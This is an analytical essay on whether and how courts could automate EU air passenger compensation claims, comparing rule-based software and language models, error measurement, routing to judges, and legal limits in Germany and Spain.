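5. Could the airline have avoided the delay by taking all reasonable measures? This is an evaluation, and the judge may need to know which aircraft and crews were available that afternoon.

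It makes sense to ask early how many minutes of the delay the restriction caused. The passenger keeps her claim if at least 180 of the 220 minutes remain, so the restriction must account for more than 40. If the airline attributes only 35 minutes to air traffic control and does not argue that these led to further delay, its defence fails even if the weather was terrible. Software can identify such cases without evaluating anything.

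The judgment also makes the least substantiated defences easier to process. Software can check by extraction whether the airline has named an event behind the restriction and filed evidence of it. If the airline has done neither, its defence is incomplete under the October ruling, and nobody needs to assess the weather over the Balkans. However, there is a serious risk that the program will overlook an exhibit and cause an airline with a good defence to lose.

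Causation is harder to automate. In a case reported in Agence Europe's *Air passenger compensation*, a breakdown of security checks at Cologne-Bonn airport had held up passengers for an earlier flight. European Air Charter decided to wait for them and moved the next flight, from Düsseldorf to Varna in Bulgaria, to a replacement aircraft. The Varna flight arrived more than three hours late. On 4 March 2026 the General Court ruled (T-656/24) that an airline cannot rely on the earlier event if its own free decision caused the later delay. According to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, the decision breaks the causal link if it was the determining cause and the airline had no obligation to take it, in particular no legal one. A program that searched the file for "airport security failure" would find the phrase but overlook the airline's decision to wait, which may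 defeat the defence.

A program cannot rely on the type of event either. The Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that a shortage of baggage loaders at Cologne airport could be an extraordinary circumstance (C-405/23), even though "staff shortage" sounds like an airline's own problem. The shortage delayed a flight to Kos, and the loaders worked for the airport operator, as Agence Europe's *Rights of air passengers* explains. The decision tree therefore needs at least one further question for "staff shortage", about who employed the staff.

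Even when an event clearly qualifies as an extraordinary circumstance, someone must still decide whether the airline took reasonable measures. Lightning struck an Austrian Airlines aircraft that was due to carry a passenger from Romania to Austria, and the passenger arrived more than seven hours late on a replacement. The Court held that a lightning strike is an extraordinary circumstance if it leads to mandatory safety inspections, but it left the Austrian court to assess the airline's measures, according to Khaleej Times' *Lightning strikes can exempt airlines from compensation, EU court says*. Software cannot look up how many hours a competent airline should need to find another aircraft at a Romanian airport.

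### Files that do not fit the tree

A program that looks up one flight at a time can wrongly reject claims for missed connections. Suppose the passenger to Greece had booked a single journey through Munich. Her first flight lands 40 minutes late, she misses the second, and she reaches Greece five hours late. The Court of Justice counts the delay at the final destination and measures the distance in a straight line from the first airport to the last, so the airline owes her 400 euros unless it has a defence. A program that checks only the flight to Munich finds a short trip and a 40-minute delay, and proposes to reject the claim. It could avoid this by reading the whole booking before it looks up any flight. But it has to establish that the flights belonged to one booking, since two separate tickets normally mean two separate journeys.

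Rerouting causes the opposite problem, because one journey can lead to two claims. If an airline cancels a flight and the passenger accepts a substitute that also arrives at least three hours late, she may be entitled to compensation twice. Software that searches for duplicates by name and date would probably mark the second claim as a duplicate. The program also needs the original schedule, since the substitute flight may have been on time by its own timetable.

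Claims companies' templates can hide the facts that make a claim unusual. Four hundred statements of claim may be identical for eleven pages, and then one mentions that the airline has already paid part of the money, or that the passenger flew on a staff ticket. Current law excludes people who travel at a reduced fare that the public cannot buy. A language model asked to summarise the claim may leave out the unusual sentence because the rest of the text is so standard. A court can easily deal with this without AI by comparing each pleading with the template word by word. A rule can filter out the many trivial differences, such as names and dates, and a person can review the rest.

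A passenger can find out when her aircraft landed and perhaps what the weather was like, but only the airline has the slot messages, maintenance logs and crew rosters. In the Warsaw case the court knew to the minute when air traffic control had assigned the slot and when the airline had reported that it was ready. An airline can file only the records that support its account, and neither kind of software can read a document that nobody has filed.

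One advantage of mass claims is that the same airline explains the same flight many times. If it blames congestion in one file and a thunderstorm in another, software can find the contradiction much faster than a judge who sees only one of the files. The right to be heard governs what the judge may then do with material from another case.

### Where the two kinds of software go wrong

Rule-based systems and language models fail in different ways on the same question, so a check designed for one may miss the errors of the other.

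| Question | Typical error of a rule-based system | Typical error of a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Operating airline | Takes it from the flight number and names the partner airline | Picks an airline mentioned elsewhere in the letter |
| Distance | Adds up the flights of a connecting journey | Estimates the distance instead of calculating it |
| Arrival delay | Subtracts times from different time zones | Confuses scheduled and actual arrival |
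| Cause of a restriction | Stops at a code or keyword | Invents a storm that the airline never mentioned |
| Extraordinary circumstances | Gives every event of one type the same result | Follows an outdated ruling, or the more confident pleading |
| Reasonable measures | Has no rule for the facts | Writes a plausible assessment without evidence |

The time zone error could easily occur in the Greek case. Suppose the flight was due at 14:00 local time in summer and landed at 17:40. The airline's record uses UTC, which is three hours behind Greece, so it shows 14:40. A program that subtracts 14:00 from 14:40 finds a delay of 40 minutes. It will make this mistake for every passenger on the flight, which makes the error relatively easy to find. A language model might misread only one letter in 200, and that error would be harder to find.

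Extraction also depends on the quality of the document. The introduction to Tageblatt's *Flugverspätungen* (2026), an AFP report on the October ruling, wrongly states that the judges in Luxembourg overturned the decision of a Polish court. The report below it correctly refers to the ruling of the General Court, whose German name is *Gericht*, "court". Rzeczpospolita attributes the slot decision to the control tower in Katowice, but according to the judgment it resulted from airspace restrictions over two other countries. These are small errors by human writers, but a language model summarising either article might repeat them in fluent prose. An airline's letter is also a secondhand account. The program should therefore record the source of each fact and mark those that rest only on one party's word.

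Even the best available document can contain a contradiction. In the Warsaw case, air traffic control assigned the flight a 16:30 slot, and at 15:04 the airline asked to leave earlier. EIUS's text of the judgment records that this request did not lead to an earlier departure, but the aircraft took off at 16:02, 28 minutes before the slot. There may be a simple explanation, such as a later message. A rule that compares the slot and takeoff times would detect the mismatch, while a language model might well give a consistent account that leaves it out.

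The German court presidents gave no error rates for the programs described earlier, so a court that buys or builds one will have to measure accuracy on its own files. It should measure each question in the tree separately, because an overall figure would combine answers about the flight distance, which are nearly always right, with answers about the airline's defence, which may often be wrong.

High accuracy on each fact can still leave many faulty files. Suppose a program extracts eight facts per file and gets each one right 98 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, only 85 percent of the files have no errors. Among Cologne's 12,562 suits from the first half of 2026, about 1,900 would contain at least one wrong fact. At 99.5 percent accuracy per fact, about 500 still would. The true number may be lower, since errors tend to cluster in badly scanned documents. Many errors would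 also be harmless. For example, recording a delay of 225 minutes instead of 220 leads to the same 400 euros. A useful test therefore counts wrong facts and, separately, the files in which a wrong fact changed the result.

Accuracy figures for legal classification are easy to misread. Suppose airlines prove extraordinary circumstances in ten out of a hundred contested files. A program that always rejects the defence is 90 percent accurate, yet it is wrong in all ten files the airline deserved to win. The court should ask both how often the program rejects good defences and how often it accepts bad ones.

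For evaluations, it is also difficult to decide what the right answer is. Old judgments are a poor standard if they relied on a view of air traffic control that the Court has since rejected. A better standard would be the decisions of two judges who decide the same test files without seeing each other's results. On questions where the judges frequently disagree, the program's agreement with one of them is weak evidence of its quality, and those questions should probably stay with a judge.

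### Which claims go to a judge

Routing rules based on the tree determine where each file goes. The software can propose a decision if every answer the file needs comes from a lookup, a calculation or an extraction that a reviewer can check against a document. In practice, this means that the file involves a single flight and an undisputed passenger, the delay data all fall clearly on the same side of three hours, and the airline has either not answered or raised nothing that needs an evaluation. A file goes straight to a judge if the airline has named an event behind the delay and filed evidence of it, or if the distance or delay is so close to a threshold that a small error would change the amount of compensation.

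The Greek case could take either route, depending on what the airline files. As long as the airline relies on its single-sentence defence, software can prepare a proposed decision for 400 euros, and the reviewer checks that no exhibit is missing. Whether the court must first invite the airline to complete its defence is a question of procedural fairness. If the airline then files the slot message and a weather report, the case requires evaluation and should go to a judge without a proposed result.

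Such a transfer has to be possible at any time before the decision. At least four events should trigger it:

- The delay data conflict in a way that affects the result. If the passenger claims 220 minutes and the airline 215, the proposal can go ahead, but if the airline claims 175, a judge has to decide whose record is right.
- A party raises an argument that the tree does not contain. The program needs an answer called "other" for every question, since otherwise it will force the argument into the nearest category.
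- A party seems unable to protect their own interests, perhaps because of age, illness or language. Software will often miss this, so court staff and the parties themselves must be able to request the transfer.
- There is doubt about an assignment. Two companies may claim for the same passenger, or the passenger may sue although she has already transferred her right. A search by name, flight and date will find most such pairs, but a person must examine the documents, not least because a rerouted passenger may really have two claims.

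Making the language model's own confidence score the main trigger would be unwise, because the score may be high even when the model has made up a storm. Rules about the file itself, such as "the airline has attached an exhibit", are cruder, but a lawyer can read them and a party can argue that the court has broken them.

When a claim is transferred to a judge for a reason that concerns the whole flight, the other undecided claims from that flight should be transferred too. Suppose 150 passengers on the aircraft to Greece have sued, and in the ninetieth case the airline produces evidence of a severe storm. The program should stop all proposals for that flight that are not yet decisions until a judge has examined the evidence. The first 89 passengers may already have judgments for 400 euros that the airline can no longer challenge, while the other 61 could lose on the same facts. A court can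 reduce this risk by asking the airline for all its evidence on the flight when the first claim arrives.

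## Testing whether automation is justified for a class of claims

That software can prepare a correct result for a claim does not settle whether a court should use it. The usual argument for using software on mass claims has four premises:

- Delay can defeat a small claim, because people give up.
- Judges and officials also make mistakes, and they decide similar cases differently.
- The claims raise only a few questions, which software can answer.
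- A person remains responsible for the result.

A premise can hold for one class of claims and fail for another, so a court has to define the class before it tests the premises. "Air passenger claims" is too broad a class, but "claims about a single flight in which the airline has not answered" is narrow enough.

### Testing the premises

Delay is a serious problem for small claims, mainly because some passengers give up and the airline keeps the whole sum. The lost interest is small by comparison. *Acceso a la justicia en tiempos de IA* (Cantero Gamito, 2024) cites an average of 237 days for civil and commercial cases in the EU. At 5 percent a year, a passenger who waits that long for 400 euros loses about 13 euros in interest.

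It is hard to say how many consumers give up on their claims because of delay. Cantero Gamito reports that only 3 percent of consumer disputes reach a court, and that a case costs between 10 and 50 percent of its value. But 81 percent of consumers with a problem go straight to the trader, and 65 percent of those are fairly or very satisfied with the response. Many of the other 97 percent therefore never needed a judge, and cost may deter others more than delay does. A court can learn more from its own files by counting how many claimants withdraw or stop replying as the months pass.

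Faster judgments also shorten only the part of the wait that the court causes. Paola Dore and Maria Pistidda flew from Milan to Alghero on 1 June 2019, on a flight that was seven hours late. Nobody disputed that the compensation for this was 250 euros each, but easyJet refused to pay because the passengers had not claimed through its online portal. The first hearing took place in December 2021, thirty months after the flight, but the claim had been with the court for only six of those months. By the time the passengers won in the Court of Appeal in November 2022, in *Paola Dore & Anor v EasyJet Airline Company Ltd* (2022), the costs far exceeded the amount claimed.

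The premise about human error is well supported. Peluso Lopes (2025), in *Bias in Adjudication and the Promise of AI*, summarises research showing that judges are prone to hindsight bias, confirmation bias and stereotyping. She rejects the conclusion that AI should therefore replace them, because AI's errors can be hard to detect and affect far more people. Solove and Matsumi (2024) object that automated decisions often rely too much on quantifiable data, which changes the nature of the decision.

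*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, points out that judges can use information that a program lacks, such as signs of remorse. This objection to automation is weaker for flight delays than for most decisions about people. When a court decides a passenger claim on paper, the judge and the program see the same documents, so any advantage the judge has must come from understanding them better. A court can measure whether judges do. Judges also respond to irrelevant cues and get tired, but until the court has made that measurement, their mistakes don't justify using any particular program.

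Courts have also said that these claims raise few questions. In an earlier case, *Bott v Ryanair*, the Court of Appeal described making such a claim as largely mechanical and formulaic. But it was explaining why solicitors who send undisputed claims to an airline are not providing litigation services, and the description does not fit every claim that ends up in court. In the easyJet case, the delay and the sum were undisputed, and the remaining question was whether someone had properly filled in a web form, which no decision tree for flight delays would have included. It took three courts and six pieces of new material to establish that a claims company had entered Pistidda's booking reference next to Dore's name.

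In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication*, 2026), Eric Alston and William Lehr name three kinds of case that they think no algorithm can settle: those with new facts that the law did not foresee, those governed by a standard so imprecise that even settled facts do not determine who wins, and those that require a judge to weigh things that have no common measure. The standard of "all reasonable measures" is imprecise in this way, so a class that includes contested defences fails this test, while a class of unanswered claims usually passes.

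The premise about responsibility is ambiguous, because a court president who approved the software may be responsible for its mistakes without having seen any of the files. A proposed decision also needs a reviewer, but thorough review uses up much of the time that the software was supposed to save. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that risk scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that judges often override them. A court that wants both thorough review and a large saving should ask where the saving will come from. The opposite danger is token review. According to *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), critics of recent UK data law fear that the law will encourage it.

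### Automated claim handling before suit

The easyJet judgment concerns software that handles claims before they reach a court. easyJet's barrister argued that an airline can process so many claims at a proportionate cost only if the procedure is fully automated. Lord Justice Males thought this was probably true. He added that an easy online system is strongly in the interests of passengers, who get their money quickly without paying a lawyer or a claims company. He thought it was also strongly in the public interest, because courts should only have to deal with issues that need a court.

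The system easyJet used was not simple enough for passengers. When it could not match the booking, it sent an automatic email asking the passengers to start again, without showing what they had entered or which field was wrong. Lord Justice Birss said that such a system risks being a material obstacle to claims, which the regulation does not allow. Showing the entered data in that email would probably have avoided the litigation.

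Males listed four requirements for an online system that passengers must use before they sue:

1. The airline's terms make clear that its use is compulsory.
2. Passengers can save a copy of the claim, and the airline strongly advises them to do so.
3. The airline explains in advance if a mistake in one field can lead to rejection.
4. If the system rejects a claim for that reason, the automatic reply makes this clear.

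easyJet's version met none of them. The passengers would have won anyway, because the terms in force when they booked said only that they "may" use the online form, and the airline had all the details it needed more than 28 days before they sued. The requirements are nevertheless a good specification for a court's own intake form. They cost little to program, and a passenger who can see that she typed the wrong flight number will often correct it herself.

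### A comparison per claim

If the premises hold for a class of claims, a court can compare the ways of deciding them by estimating the loss per claim:

L = eH + dD + K

Here e is the rate of wrong final outcomes, H the harm each one causes, d the number of months until the decision, D the harm per month of delay, and K the cost of handling the claim. Because e measures final outcomes, it includes only mistakes that nobody corrects. If software gets 10 percent of claims wrong and objections correct a fifth of those errors, e is 8 percent.

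These numbers are illustrative and do not come from any court. They concern a 400-euro claim like the one for the flight to Greece. H is 400 euros, the sum that ends up with the wrong party. D is 4 euros, which allows for interest and for the chance that the passenger gives up.

| | Human decision | Proposed decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong final outcomes (e) | 4% | 4% | 8% |
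| Months until decision (d) | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Handling cost (K) | €120 | €50 | €10 |
| Loss from errors (eH) | €16 | €16 | €32 |
| Loss from delay (dD) | €40 | €20 | €4 |
| Total loss (L) | €176 | €86 | €46 |

The automated decision has clearly the lowest total cost, although it is wrong twice as often. Its extra errors cost 16 euros per claim, but it saves 40 euros in handling costs compared with the proposed decision and 110 euros compared with the human one. Even if 18 percent of its final outcomes were wrong, its total cost would be no higher than that of the proposed decision. Few people would accept a court with that error rate, so a court that reaches this result should reconsider H.

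With the error rates in the table, the automated decision has a lower loss than the proposed one only if H is below 1,400 euros, three and a half times the claim. A court might choose a higher value for H because wrong judgments reduce trust in it, or because airlines that win cases they should lose will reject more claims. The court should choose H before it sees the results, since otherwise it can pick a value that favours the system it has already bought.

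If reviewers rubber-stamp every proposal and e rises to 8 percent, the formula gives a loss of 102 euros for proposed decisions, up from 86. The court then pays for reviewers and waits for them, with the same error rate as if it had automated the decisions.

K has to include the cost of the system itself. Suppose building, testing and supervising it costs 500,000 euros over five years. Cologne would receive about 125,000 passenger suits in that time at its 2026 rate, so the system would cost 4 euros per claim. A court with 500 suits a year would pay 200 euros per claim, more than the 120 euros assumed for a human decision.

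### What the formula leaves out

L stays the same whichever party the errors hurt. Suppose eight in a hundred outcomes are wrong. If four favour the airline and four favour passengers, the airline's gains and losses cancel out. But each passenger usually has only one case, so the four who wrongly lost get nothing from the four who wrongly won. If all eight errors go against passengers, the airline gains 3,200 euros from them with no change in L. A court should therefore set separate limits for wrongly rejected and wrongly granted claims.

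An average error rate can also hide errors that repeat in one type of claim. In a batch of 10,000 claims, 1,000 might involve a connecting flight. If the program gets 800 of these wrong and every other claim right, its overall error rate is 8 percent, but its error rate for passengers with a connection is 80 percent. A programmer may correct such an error in an afternoon, but the correction doesn't help passengers whose judgments are already final.

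Courts must respect some rights even when ignoring them would be faster. Suppose a court could save 15 euros per claim by no longer reading the passenger's reply to the airline's defence. The reply changes the result in only one case in a hundred, and the extra errors would cost 4 euros per claim, so under the formula, the court should stop reading replies. *Observing the Effects of Automating the Judicial System with Behavioral Equivalence* attributes this mistake to the assumption that a court produces only outcomes and their justifications.

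Peluso Lopes gives a practical reason to reject that assumption. In the psychological research she reviews, people accept a decision more readily if they consider the procedure fair, even when they lose. They judge fairness by whether they could put their case and whether the authority was neutral, tried to be fair and treated them with respect. A court could add a term for these factors to the formula, but large enough savings could then still outweigh the right to be heard. The court would do better to treat procedural rights as conditions and calculate L only for options that meet them.

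### Experiments comparing language models with judges

Nobody has published e for air passenger files, but several recent experiments compare language models with judges or test them on legal tasks. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago ran two of the best known. In the first, *Judge AI* (2025), they gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier study. The case had four versions, combining a sympathetic or unsympathetic defendant with a lower court decision that followed or departed from precedent.

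Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o, but sympathy did not. Law students had reacted the same way, while the judges had done the opposite. Posner and Saran tried to make the model behave more like a judge by changing its instructions, but failed.

In their second experiment, *Silicon Formalism*, GPT-5 and 61 US federal judges had to decide which jurisdiction's law applied after a driver giving a friend a lift had an accident that injured the friend. According to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, the versions of the case differed in where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the law laid down a rule or a more flexible standard. All of GPT-5's answers were correct. The judges reached inconsistent results and occasionally made factual or legal errors, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare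 to Human Ones?*, which reports on a lecture Posner gave in April 2026.

Posner and Saran count every departure from the law as an error, although a judge who applies a flexible standard may be using discretion that the law allows. In the lecture, Posner doubted that the model's strictness is an advantage and asked whether anyone would want law students as judges. Such strictness might well be an advantage for the fixed parts of a passenger claim. The regulation gives the same 400 euros to a sympathetic passenger and an unpleasant one, and a judge who distinguishes between them is making a mistake.

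Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, tested the conflict between rules and fairness on a larger scale. In six experiments with about 50,000 decisions, they compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. The models' decisions were more rigid and varied less than the people's. Less variation is welcome when 150 passengers sue over the same flight, but it also means that a model that misunderstands the rule will misapply it in most of their cases.

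Air claims also require judgments of reasonableness. Law professor Christopher Buccafusco and computer scientists Emily Wenger and Nirav Patel studied whether chatbots judge what is reasonable as people do. They found good performance in some areas and worrying trends in others, according to Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What's "Reasonable"?* (2026). Their study concerns what an ordinary reasonable person would think or do. Whether an airline took "all reasonable measures" depends on what a competent airline would have done with its aircraft and crews at the time, so a chatbot's agreement with ordinary people would prove little about its ability to judge these claims.

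A Polish test produced much worse results. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes how several models took the qualifying exam for the National Appeal Chamber, which decides public procurement disputes. GPT-4.1 extracted formal information such as dates and parties with over 97 percent accuracy. When given retrieved material, it reached up to 88.4 percent. But its written ruling, the best of any model's, scored only 37 out of 100, and across all models, legal reasoning was less than 40 percent accurate.

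Part of the difference between this result and GPT-5's perfect score comes from the model, since GPT-4.1 is older. A court buying software now would get something considerably better than either. The task probably matters too, because in Chicago the model applied the governing law to a short set of facts, while in Poland it had to write a complete ruling, which is closer to what a proposed decision requires. In the Polish study, another language model also graded the answers, and its grades differed substantially from the human examiners'. A court should therefore have people measure errors.

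Another risk in mass claims is that the program may favour airlines because they have professional lawyers, while many passengers write their own letters. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) uses language models of differing ability as advocates and 20 model configurations as judges, all of which receive exactly the same prompts. A court could adapt this design by giving its program the same facts twice, once with a polished defence and a clumsy claim and once the other way round. If the result changes, the quality of the writing is affecting the program's decisions.

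Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also warn that a tool may beat judges when it decides alone and still not improve their decisions when it advises them. Posner and Saran's results are therefore some evidence about automated decisions, but very little about decisions that a tool proposes to a judge, the kind most courts are considering.

### A right to a human decision

Some lawyers think these comparisons are irrelevant because everyone has a right to a decision by a person. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that none of four possible justifications supports such a general right: that people decide more accurately overall, that the person affected has an interest in taking part and giving reasons, that a machine's decision lacks reasons or attention to the individual, and that automation harms society. He instead proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which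 a court could enforce and which would include due process, privacy and equality.

The matter is difficult because insisting on a human decision can help people or harm them, as Huq's examples show. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, lost federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and the mistake came to light only when a conscientious official looked into it. But in Flint, Michigan, the city gave up a highly effective program for finding defective water pipes under pressure from residents, and went back to having people choose which pipes to check, which found far fewer defects.

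Huq would keep machines out of decisions that involve moral judgments or for which there is nothing suitable to predict. He also thinks that automation is not feasible for many matters that now go to trial. His article deals with machine learning that makes predictions from past data, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, which can be checked later. Nobody can check in the same way whether an airline's measures were reasonable, so calibration is possible for delay times but hardly for that part of the defence.

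The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* takes up Huq's proposal and calls for the better decision, whether a person or a machine makes it. This is attractive as long as "better" includes the procedure. If it means only a lower e, it leaves out the procedure, as the formula does.

The dignity argument applies whatever the error rate, because even a correct decision may treat people as data points if nobody has considered them as individuals. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) makes this idea more precise. Many rules could fit the same data, and each would be wrong about different people. The decision-maker usually cannot know in advance who these people are, so everyone should have the right to be treated as a possible exception.

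Much of this applies less to claims for fixed compensation, because the law sets the amount without regard to personal circumstances. A passenger who missed her sister's wedding gets the same 400 euros as one who missed nothing. Applying a rule that legislators wrote also differs from applying a pattern that software found in old cases. Passengers still have an interest in having someone consider what they have written if it does not fit the form. This supports a right to reach a person, but it does not require a person to decide every unanswered claim, and making passengers wait two years for a judge also shows them little respect.

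Posner has another reason for wanting people to decide close cases: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." A judge who chose between two defensible results can explain the choice and face criticism for it. A language model also produces reasons, but Posner points out that these may not be what led to its answer. His argument applies to evaluations, not to numerical comparisons such as whether 220 minutes is more than 180.

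### Cheap justice and the development of the law

Cantero Gamito raises a political objection. She accepts that automation could give more people access to justice, but warns of a low-cost version in which standardisation leads to superficial treatment. Software would replace judges for everyone except people with large claims.

Defenders of automation usually reply that small claims would otherwise often get no decision at all, and that a careful judgment is worth little to someone who gives up before it arrives. This reply is strong if automation brings in people who would otherwise not claim, but weak if the same claims companies file the same claims and the court merely processes them more cheaply.

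The table above gives the objection some support. Because H depends on the size of the claim, the formula allows more errors in a 250-euro case than in a 600-euro one, even though 250 euros may matter more to one passenger than 600 to another. A court can avoid this by setting the same maximum error rate for claims of all sizes and spending part of the savings on contested files. The charge of cheap justice is fair if the court uses all the savings to cut staff.

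Small claims also develop the law. The October 2026 ruling on air traffic control began with a claim for 400 euros. In the UK Supreme Court's *Lipton and another v BA Cityflyer Ltd* (2024), two passengers established that a captain's illness does not normally excuse an airline from paying. A program that reproduces earlier rulings will not correct their errors. *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (Ebrahimi Afrouzi, 2024) argues that even if an AI system correctly predicted what a good judge would decide, its prediction would rest on correlations such as patterns of syntax in legal texts. That would be a poor basis for later cases, because judges need a reason they can follow or reject.

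Very few of the 100,000 or so suits that German courts expect in a year will change the law, and unanswered claims are especially unlikely to. Automating unanswered claims could give judges more time for the rest. But lawyers may stop making new arguments if they expect the program to ignore them. A court can reduce this risk by sending a random share of ordinary claims to judges for a full decision. This also keeps judges familiar with ordinary cases and provides current human decisions to compare with the program's.

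### Removing disputes at their source

Before a court automates its judgments, it should ask whether the disputes need to reach it. Males observed in the easyJet case that the airline can tell from its computer which flights were late and who was on them. He had no evidence on the point, but thought easyJet should not find it difficult to contact these passengers, and had no doubt that it suited the airline if some never claimed. The 2026 reform will require airlines to tell passengers how to claim, but will not require them to pay automatically.

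Automatic payment would remove the uncontested claims first and leave disputes about extraordinary circumstances. Software for uncontested claims would therefore be a risky investment if it needed ten years to recover its cost.

Mediation is less suited to claims for fixed sums. Splitting 400 euros is quick, but it gives the passenger half of what she is owed or makes the airline pay 200 euros it does not owe. Cantero Gamito notes that settlements with traders do not always match the remedy the law provides. Mediation makes more sense when the parties also disagree about hotel bills or lost luggage, where the amount is not fixed.

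Collective proceedings can decide a shared question once, but they can be slow. The UK Civil Aviation Authority took Ryanair to court over flights affected by its pilots' strike in 2018, so that one case replaced the same argument in thousands of files. New Law Journal's *Flight compensation* (2022) reports that Ryanair argued the strike was an extraordinary circumstance and lost its appeal in February 2022. Even then, the authority advised passengers to wait before pursuing their claims because Ryanair might go to the Supreme Court.

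A collective action also works well with software. Once a judge has decided whether the storm excuses the airline, the remaining questions for each passenger on that flight are mostly about the booking and the sum, and software can prepare those. Where such an action is available, the court should include it in the comparison of L, because automation then has an alternative besides individual human decisions.

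### A checklist for a class of claims

A court or authority should be able to show that all five of the following conditions hold for the class it wants to automate. Unanswered claims about a single flight can meet them.

1. The rules are clear enough that two lawyers who read the same file separately nearly always reach the same result.
2. The data are reliable. The facts that decide the case come from a source that the court can check and that neither party controls alone. An airport's record of the arrival time meets this condition, while an unsupported sentence in the airline's letter does not.
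3. The stakes are low and the decision is reversible. An airline or passenger can repay 400 euros, but only while the law still allows someone to reopen the decision. Housing assistance is different, because a later correction does not undo months without a home.
4. The court has measured how its own judges perform on the same kind of file. A small test is not enough. To distinguish reliably between error rates of 4 and 8 percent, it needs about 550 files decided each way, or fewer if both judges and software decide the same ones. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, notes that one evaluation of a system can often serve for many decisions, which keeps the cost down. He also proposes that certain model updates should require a new procedure. A court should at least repeat its test when the supplier replaces the model.
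5. There is a working route to a person, and the people who need it use it. In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?*, Huq warns that appeals can increase the error rate if mainly wealthy parents challenge low grades that were correct and persuade fallible officials to raise them. The equivalent here would be an airline that objects to every judgment while passengers hardly ever do. The court should therefore count objections and successful objections for each side, and compare them with the errors that it finds in randomly chosen files.

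## Finding the legal authority for an automated decision

Even if a class of claims meets every condition on that checklist, the law may still require a person to decide them. Before a court or authority buys software, it has to find out whether a judge must decide, whether an authority may decide without an official, whether data protection law restricts the decision, and whether the system counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. The answer to one of these questions rarely settles another. For example, a drafting tool can be high-risk under the AI Act even if it leaves every judgment to a judge, and a program that issues decisions by itself can fall outside the Act altogether.

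### Judgments in Germany

Article 92 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, entrusts judicial power to "the judges". In *Grundlagenpapier 2026* (2026), the presidents of the higher regional courts take this to mean human beings, so an algorithm may not make the final decision in a judge's place. They think a court that let AI determine the result would also violate Article 101, which gives everyone a right to their lawful judge. The federal government (Bundesregierung) likewise insists in *Einsatz, Chancen und Risiken künstlicher Intelligenz in der Justiz* (2026), its reply to a parliamentary question, that a human must always make the final decision and take responsibility for it.

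This rules out automated judgments, including those that a judge would review only if a party asked. In *Grundlagenpapier 2026*, the presidents demand, as a principle for future systems, that everyone have access to a human who reviews the decision and gives individual reasons. Read alone, this principle could allow software to decide first, but it is weak support for such a system because the presidents derive it partly from the right to a lawful judge.

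German courts nevertheless issue automated orders in large numbers. In the order for payment procedure (*Mahnverfahren*), a creditor states who owes what and why, and the court sends the debtor an order to pay without examining whether the debt exists. The Code of Civil Procedure expressly permits machine processing. The debtor has two weeks to object, and if they do, the case can move to ordinary proceedings. If the debtor does nothing, the creditor can obtain an enforcement order with the same effect as a default judgment. *Rechtspfleger*, senior court officers to whom Article 92 does not apply, are responsible for these orders.

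The passenger in the Greek case could use this procedure to claim her 400 euros. It would work well if the airline ignored her, but badly if the airline objected, which it can do without giving reasons. The constitution allows this degree of automation because nobody has yet decided who is right.

Assistance to judges is harder to classify. The presidents see no constitutional problem with software that records case data, but they call tools that prepare the substance of a decision a grey zone. Among these, they consider rule-based systems probably unobjectionable, because people can trace the logic in advance. They are more critical of systems that learn from data, because they think people cannot take responsibility for a result once they no longer have a sufficient overview of how it came about.

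That argument goes too far if it applies to every use of a language model. A judge cannot look inside a trainee's head either, but can check the trainee's draft against the file. The presidents also explain elsewhere in the paper that an opaque model need not make the judge's own decision opaque. A better test is whether the judge can verify the output without relying on the model. The judge can verify a delay of 220 minutes from the flight record alone, but has to repeat the whole assessment to verify that the airline took all reasonable measures.

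Article 97 protects judges' independence and so limits how a ministry may introduce such tools. According to the presidents, a ministry may not make judges use decision-support software, either directly or indirectly, for instance through efficiency targets, staffing levels or performance appraisals that assume its use. Judges must also be free to depart from a proposal without having to justify themselves. If a ministry cut posts in Cologne because a drafting tool was supposed to halve the work, it could well be indirectly forcing the remaining judges to use the tool, since they could not cope without it.

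Politicians have so far favoured the legally safer uses of AI. In *KI-Einsatz im Zivilprozess effektiv gestalten* (Justizministerkonferenz, 2026), the state justice ministers expect AI to help in mass proceedings by structuring files and setting out the parties' arguments side by side.

### Spain's two categories

Spanish legislation distinguishes between deciding and assisting. Article 56 of Royal Decree-law 6/2023 lets courts automate procedural steps and simple decisions that require no legal interpretation. Its examples include numbering pages, archiving cases, checking powers of representation and declaring a judgment final. Article 57 covers assisted acts, in which software generates all or part of a draft. The draft has no effect until the responsible judge or official validates it. The software may generate a draft only when the user wants one, and the user must be able to change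 it freely.

In *Una cartografía de las actuaciones procesales automatizadas* (2026), procedural law specialist Miquel Julià-Pijoan argues that Article 56 covers only rule-based software. First, the article requires a "suitably programmed" information system, a phrase from a 2007 statute, whereas Article 57 mentions data and algorithms. Second, automated acts must be traceable and open to justification, which is difficult for a model that has inferred its own patterns from data. Third, the legislature determines how courts must act, and a system that adjusts itself would take over part of that task.

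The argument from the wording is the strongest of these. A court can make a language model more predictable by fixing its version and settings and logging each output, but the log does not record why the model produced that output.

The legal authority for automated decisions matters to passengers because Spain's justice ministry is working on automating claims for delays, cancellations and lost luggage. Under Article 56, software could probably check that a claim is complete and send it to the airline. Julià-Pijoan envisages combining the filing, the check and the demand for payment in a single operation for the Spanish order for payment procedure. A judge must still decide whether a thunderstorm excuses the airline, because that requires legal interpretation.

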